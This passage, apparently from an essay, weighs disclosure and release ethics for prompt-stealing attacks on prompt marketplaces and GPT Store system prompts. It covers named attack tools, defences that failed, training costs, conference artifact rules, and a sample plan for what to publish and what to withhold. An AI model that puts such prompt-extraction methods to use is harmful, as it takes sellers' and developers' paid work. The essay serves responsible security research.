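The advice to take prompts off sale temporarily makes sense only if relisting them will later be safer. Yang and colleagues had no tested fix, so an author who relisted a prompt after two months would face the same attack. Even with a fix on the way, removal may cost more than it saves. Suppose a prompt earns its author $60 a month and would keep selling for two years. If there is a 10% chance that someone steals it, and theft would halve its sales, the expected loss is at most $72 (0.10 × 0.50 × $60 × 24). Taking the prompt off sale for two months would cost $120.

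These figures are invented, and a popular prompt that someone has already copied could justify a different decision. But they show why the prompt's author should normally decide. The author loses the income and can best judge how long the prompt will keep selling, whereas a marketplace may put its commission or reputation first.

Yang and colleagues also don't say which prompts count as high-risk. They suggest assessing the danger with mutual information, which estimates how much an output reveals about its prompt, but they don't propose a threshold. A marketplace could calculate this because it holds both texts, but it would have to choose the threshold itself. For an individual author, a successful theft is more useful evidence. The researcher can send the author the recovered prompt and the cost of recovering it, and let the author judge whether it is good enough to compete with the original.

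Authors also need to hear about options short of removal, such as switching to a less revealing showcase. An author who sells a $4 prompt as a hobby may reasonably decide to do nothing.

The marketplace should receive the advice at the same time as the prompt author, because it may have to change its rules or pause the listing. It should not label the page "removed because of high theft risk", since that would show anyone with a saved copy of the showcase which prompts are easiest to steal. Past buyers do not need a warning if they keep the text they paid for.

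Removing an application affects many more people. Taking Math out of OpenAI's GPT Store to protect its system prompt would have cut off a service with more than a million conversations, mainly to serve its developers' commercial interest. The developers could still choose to remove it, but they should give their users notice. If the system prompt contained something that could hurt other people, such as the key to a customer database, OpenAI would have good reason to suspend the application before discussing it with the developers.

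### Do researchers owe a fix?

There is a decent argument for requiring researchers who publish an attack to supply a fix with it. Publication makes the attack easier for other people to carry out, and the researchers usually understand it better than anyone else. A hobbyist who sells prompts can't be expected to invent a defence.

Researchers often can't supply a fix, because the marketplace controls the listing pages and knows how a less attractive showcase would affect sales. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that the unpredictability of AI systems can also complicate repairs. If researchers had to find a fix before reporting, sellers would get the warning later or not at all.

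Requiring a fix could also encourage researchers to attach a weak defence to a strong attack. Zhao and colleagues list PromptGuard among the steps they took to mitigate harm, although their own test shows that a different captioning model defeats it. Deng and colleagues say their defences make misuse of the attacks less likely to succeed, and count them among the benefits that justify publication. But their invisible changes barely reduced theft, and their detector works only after a theft has happened. Both teams deserve credit for reporting these failures in detail, but a defence that fails should not count for much when researchers or reviewers decide whether an attack is safe to publish.

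Weak defences can mislead sellers too. PromptBase told sellers that its puzzle pattern "confuses image-to-prompt generators". That may have been true of the tools available in 2023, but the pattern that Zhao and colleagues tested, at one light setting, barely hindered Prometheus. Sellers can choose a stronger setting, but those who relied on the announcement might still post pictures that they would otherwise have kept private.

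A partly effective defence can lose its benefit in the same way. Repeated text stopped about a third of Prometheus's thefts. If sellers then felt safe enough to show 1.5 times as many prompts, the attack would steal about as many as before.

An imperfect defence can still be worth using. A watermark may stop a casual thief who pastes a picture into a free tool and gives up when the result is poor. It is also easy to apply, and easy to remove if buyers complain. The main danger is describing it as protection without saying against whom. Providers can avoid giving sellers false confidence by telling them that the watermark makes copying harder for people using common tools, but that a determined attacker can still do it.

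Researchers do not have to supply a fix, but their report should be clear and include the defences they tried that did not work. A marketplace that reads about PromptGuard's failure can avoid months of work on something similar. Researchers should also test the protections that people already rely on, as Zhao and colleagues did with PromptBase's two watermark styles. This takes little extra work because they already have the attack running, and a small marketplace may have no way to run the test itself.

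For the same reason, a researcher with a new tool should offer to test the provider's own fix before publication. The provider could send 20 protected showcases and learn how often the attack succeeds, without receiving the attack code. The researcher should then change the attack to get around the fix, repeat the test, and give the provider both results.

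## What to publish and what to withhold

By the time a paper is ready, the researchers have usually reported the flaw and suggested a fix. They still have to decide what to include in the paper and what to release online with it. A team that has "published an attack" may have released anything from a success rate to a tool that anyone can run. The table lists what a prompt-stealing study could release.

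| Item | Use to a reader checking the work | Use to someone copying the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Shows what the team claims, but not whether it is right | Confirms that the attack is possible |
| The method | Shows whether the test was fair | A plan that still takes skill to carry out |
| Working code | Lets the reader rerun the test and find mistakes | Saves the programming |
| Trained attack models | Lets the reader reproduce the figures without retraining | Saves the cost of training |
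| Purchased prompts | Lets the reader compare the originals with the stolen versions | The product itself, for free |
| Recovered prompts | Shows what the attack got right and what it missed | A substitute for the product |
| A live demonstration | Lets the reader try new examples | An attack that needs no skill or equipment |

The prompts are the easiest items to misuse, because someone who downloads a purchased prompt, or a good reconstruction of it, can use it without carrying out an attack.

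Releasing a trained model makes attacks financially worthwhile for more people. An attacker who had to train PromptThief, the tool that Deng and colleagues built, would need to steal roughly 100 prompts to recoup the cost, while one who downloaded a trained copy would save money from the first prompt. Someone who wants only five prompts wouldn't pay to train the tool but might use a free copy.

### What open code and data made possible

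Shen and colleagues promised to share their PromptStealer code and their Lexica collection. Two years later, Deng and colleagues reran PromptStealer on that collection and argued that the usual scores overstate what it achieves. It helped that the material was already public, because few teams would be keen to help a rival reach that conclusion.

Other teams also used the collection to build stronger attacks. Deng and colleagues trained PromptThief on it, and Zhao and colleagues drew on it for the fixed part of Prometheus's modifier list.

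Keeping code private can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Zhao and colleagues tested defences against Prometheus but left out Glaze because its code was not public. Glaze alters artists' pictures so that AI models cannot easily imitate their style, and artists who use it cannot learn from that study whether it would stop Prometheus.

Access to code can also help readers settle doubts that a paper leaves open. Deng and colleagues write that they trained PromptThief on 61,467 Lexica examples and tested it on 12,293. But Shen and colleagues give 61,467 as the size of the whole collection, and 12,293 is a fifth of that. If Deng and colleagues' description is literally correct, the training data included the test pictures, which would inflate PromptThief's scores on Lexica, though not on the ten marketplace prompts. The description is probably a slip, because they call the 61,467 examples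 the "training split" in the same sentence. Readers with the training code could quickly check whether the test pictures were included.

### What the four teams released

Shen and colleagues had the easiest decision about data because Lexica licenses its images for non-commercial reuse with credit, and its prompts were already free to read. Their paper also includes a public link to the code.

Zhao and colleagues promised to release all their code and their dataset, and their abstract gives a URL for the code. The data is more sensitive because it includes examples from prompts on sale at PromptBase and AIFrog. If the release contains the text of those prompts, anyone can download them without paying the sellers. The sellers had agreed to "scientific use" but may not have expected a public download.

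Yang and colleagues released PRSA's source code, scripts, and the datasets they judged free of ethical concerns. The archive record, *Artifact Evaluation Submission for USENIX Sec '25 paper "PRSA"* (2025), lists 2.8 GB of files as publicly available since May 30, 2025. Yang and colleagues say they omitted "sensitive implementation details" to protect prompt developers. They don't explain what these details were or whether the public code contains them, so readers can't tell how complete the release is.

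Yang and colleagues also put a live version of PRSA online so that people could verify the attack. A live tool is easy to misuse, but its hosts can limit how often people use it or switch it off, which they cannot do with code that people have already downloaded. PRSA's code is also public, so switching off the live version would stop only people who cannot run the code themselves.

Deng and colleagues describe their release inconsistently. In their open-science statement, they first call the source code publicly available. They then say that the public repository holds both attack and defence code during review, but that after acceptance they will keep only the defence code public and share the attack code only with verified researchers who ask. In their ethics section, however, they say that only reviewers could get the full attack code during review.

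Both accounts of the review period could be true if only reviewers knew the repository's address. Otherwise, anyone who found the repository could have copied the attack. The final paper, published in August 2026 after the conference had accepted it, still describes the removal as a future step. Readers will therefore probably find the defence code online but have to ask for the attack code.

None of the four teams mentions a trained attack model in its release statement. Prometheus works without one, but for PromptStealer and PromptThief, the trained model is the item that would save an attacker the most money.

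### How USENIX combines openness and ethics

Three of the four papers appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference, and the Prometheus paper appeared at another, NDSS. For its 2027 symposium, USENIX still requires every submission to have an open-science appendix explaining how to get the paper's code, data and other materials (which it calls "artifacts") or why the authors cannot provide them. USENIX required an ethics appendix in 2026 but now only strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject one on ethical grounds.

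USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release an artifact, along with licensing restrictions and harm to people in the study. Its 2026 wording described the same concern as keeping methods from hostile use "before defenses are deployed". That suits a software bug that someone will eventually fix, but nobody has a reliable defence against prompt stealing, so a team following the 2026 wording would not have known when to release its code. The current wording removes the time limit, but it also makes it easier to withhold code forever.

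Authors can show reviewers material that they withhold from the public. USENIX asks authors to submit even sensitive artifacts where possible, and to state in the appendix which ones they will not release. Reviewers must keep the submitted artifacts confidential, but they can run the attack and decide whether the reason for withholding it is convincing. If an artifact can be public, the paper's acceptance depends on the authors releasing it, and a separate committee checks that they have.

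Under the 2026 artifact rules, if reviewers rejected a team's reason for withholding something, the team had to provide it or lose its place at the conference. A team would also lose its place for restricting access to harmless material. USENIX recommended putting sensitive material in a permanent archive that releases files only on request, and everything else in a public one. GitHub did not count as an archive because the rules required permanent storage.

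The 2026 ethics guidelines, which USENIX still recommends, also warn authors against relying on precedent. A team can't justify releasing a tool just by pointing out that Yang and colleagues released theirs, because the newer tool may be cheaper to run or the marketplaces may have changed.

It is less clear how firmly the conference enforces its ethics rules. In 2026, USENIX expected researchers to report a vulnerability before submitting the paper, unless they had a convincing reason to wait, and to state whom they had told. Deng and colleagues do not mention reporting to any marketplace, but the conference accepted their paper. The reviewers may have considered prompt stealing too widely known to need another report. The conference also has little influence over authors once their paper is published, and its artifact rules set no deadline for answering requests for restricted code.

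The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) is less demanding. For its 2027 meeting, it strongly encourages authors to submit their artifacts after their papers are accepted, but the evaluation is optional. A team that wants to keep its attack code private can skip it, which saves work, but readers may never learn why the code is missing. For papers about attacks, USENIX's approach is better because authors have to defend each omission to someone who can overrule them.

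### Transluce's grounds for withholding

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, usually publishes the flaws it finds, but it lists several exceptions, three of which concern what to leave out.

Researchers may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help people make biological or chemical weapons. More caution is warranted when nobody can patch the flaw. The same comparison of harm and benefit applies to a $4 prompt, though the potential harm is much smaller. Publishing recovered prompts clearly fails this test, because a hundred of them would teach readers little but give a thief a hundred products. Publishing the method passes, because sellers and marketplaces need to understand the risk and earlier papers already explain the basic attack.

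Whether to release a trained attack model is harder to decide. A marketplace could use the model to test its watermarks, but anyone else could use it to get prompts without paying. Transluce allows itself to give developers more detail than it gives the public. Similarly, a research team can test a marketplace's watermarks without handing over the model.

Transluce may also hold back some test items, such as attack strings, to check later whether a developer has fixed the problem. An attack on showcases has no such strings to withhold, but a team can keep some of its test pictures private. Suppose the attack succeeds on 18 of 40 public examples and 9 of 20 private ones. If it succeeds on 4 of the public examples and 8 of the private ones after a marketplace introduces a defence, the marketplace has probably tuned that defence to the examples it could see.

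Readers cannot check results on private examples, so the team should report results on the public and private sets separately. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The team could later use the hash to prove that it had not swapped in easier examples.

The privacy exception lets Transluce redact sensitive personal information. This exception matters less for prompt stealing, because most prompts describe a picture or a task, not a person. But a research team may still hold personal information in volunteers' answers, sellers' emails or a system prompt that includes a developer's contact details. Yang and colleagues cited data privacy when they withheld the system prompts they recovered from GPTs. They don't say that those prompts contained personal details, so "commercial secrecy" seems a more accurate term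 for what they were protecting.

None of these exceptions is written for a prompt that a researcher bought from someone who still sells it. Weighing harm against benefit will usually lead to the right decision, but a marketplace study should say directly that it is withholding the prompt because it is someone else's product.

### Is restricted access worth the trouble?

Restricted access is a compromise between publishing code and keeping it private. Applicants explain why they want the code, and someone decides whether the reason is good enough. Deng and colleagues promise to share their code with verified researchers doing legitimate security analysis, but don't explain how they will verify applicants.

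The authors are poorly placed to judge requests for the code. A researcher may have good reason to want it to show that the attack is weaker than claimed, which gives the authors a reason to refuse. Deng and colleagues did not face this problem when they criticised PromptStealer, but someone who wants to criticise PromptThief might. The decision would be fairer if the authors published their criteria and let someone outside the team hear appeals.

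Simple tests of legitimacy also exclude people with good reasons to apply for the code. A university email address is easy to check, but a prompt author who wants to test a showcase, or the owner of a small marketplace, probably doesn't have one. These applicants don't need the code if the research team will run the tool on pictures they send in.

A more serious problem is that a capable reader may be able to rebuild the model without anyone's permission. Deng and colleagues name the public model they started from and the public data they trained it on, give the number of training rounds, and describe how they rewarded the model. Training took about 200 hours on a rented graphics processor, while PromptStealer took only 53 hours and cost $95. A skilled programmer would still have to write the code and fix its mistakes.

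A vaguer description would prevent readers from judging the work and still give a determined attacker the main idea. For prompt stealing, restricting access to the tool is still useful because it mostly stops casual users, who want a handful of prompts and are unlikely to spend weeks rebuilding it. It does little against someone who plans to copy thousands of prompts and resell them.

People approved to use restricted attack code can share it, and the risk grows with each copy. Researchers should therefore restrict only the parts that save an attacker the most work, and should not claim that restricting the code controls the attack.

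### A release decision for one marketplace study

Suppose a team buys 200 image prompts from two marketplaces for about $800. It spends $400 training a new tool, which recovers working substitutes for 90 of the prompts. The team also writes 60 prompts of its own, makes showcases for them and runs the same attack on them. It has reported the results to the marketplaces and sellers, and plans to submit its paper to USENIX Security by January 26, 2027. USENIX freezes the artifacts three days after that deadline, so the team has to decide before then which ones to publish and which to withhold.

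| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Success rates, costs and failures | Publish |
| Method | Publish |
| Scoring code and defence code | Publish |
| Attack code | Restrict for one year, then decide again |
| Trained attack model | Show to reviewers, but do not release |
| The 200 purchased prompts | Show to reviewers if the licences allow it |
| Recovered versions of those prompts | Show a sample to reviewers, then delete |
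| The team's own 60 prompts, with recovered versions | Publish 40 and keep 20 private |
| Live demonstration | Do not host one |

The scoring code measures how close a stolen prompt comes to the original. It doesn't help anyone steal a prompt, so the team has no good reason to restrict it. With the code and the 40 public examples, any reader can recalculate some of the scores and see what a successful theft looks like. The examples can also replace a live demonstration, because readers can look at saved results but can't upload a seller's picture.

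The 40 examples can't prove that the attack worked on commercial prompts. Another team could check by buying the same 200 prompts, so the authors should give approved researchers a list of the marketplace listings. The list should not mark which 90 prompts the tool recovered, because that would help a thief if the list leaked. The check will become less complete as some listings disappear.

Reviewers may not be able to see every purchased prompt, because a licence as strict as ProPrompt's could forbid sharing even a confidential copy. USENIX allows for such legal constraints if the authors explain them in the appendix. The team could ask the seller for permission or show reviewers only the scores.

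The trained model is the hardest item to justify withholding, because nobody can cheaply reproduce the exact figures without it. But an approved researcher can use the attack code to train another copy for $400, which is reasonable for a serious check but too much for someone who only wants a few $4 prompts. If the researcher can't afford it, the team can run the original model on pictures the researcher chooses.

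The team should promise to answer each request for the attack code within 30 days and name someone outside the group to hear appeals. After a year, it should release the code if an equally good tool is public, or if the marketplaces have adopted a defence that still works when the attacker adapts. If neither has happened, the team can extend the restriction for another year and explain why in the repository.
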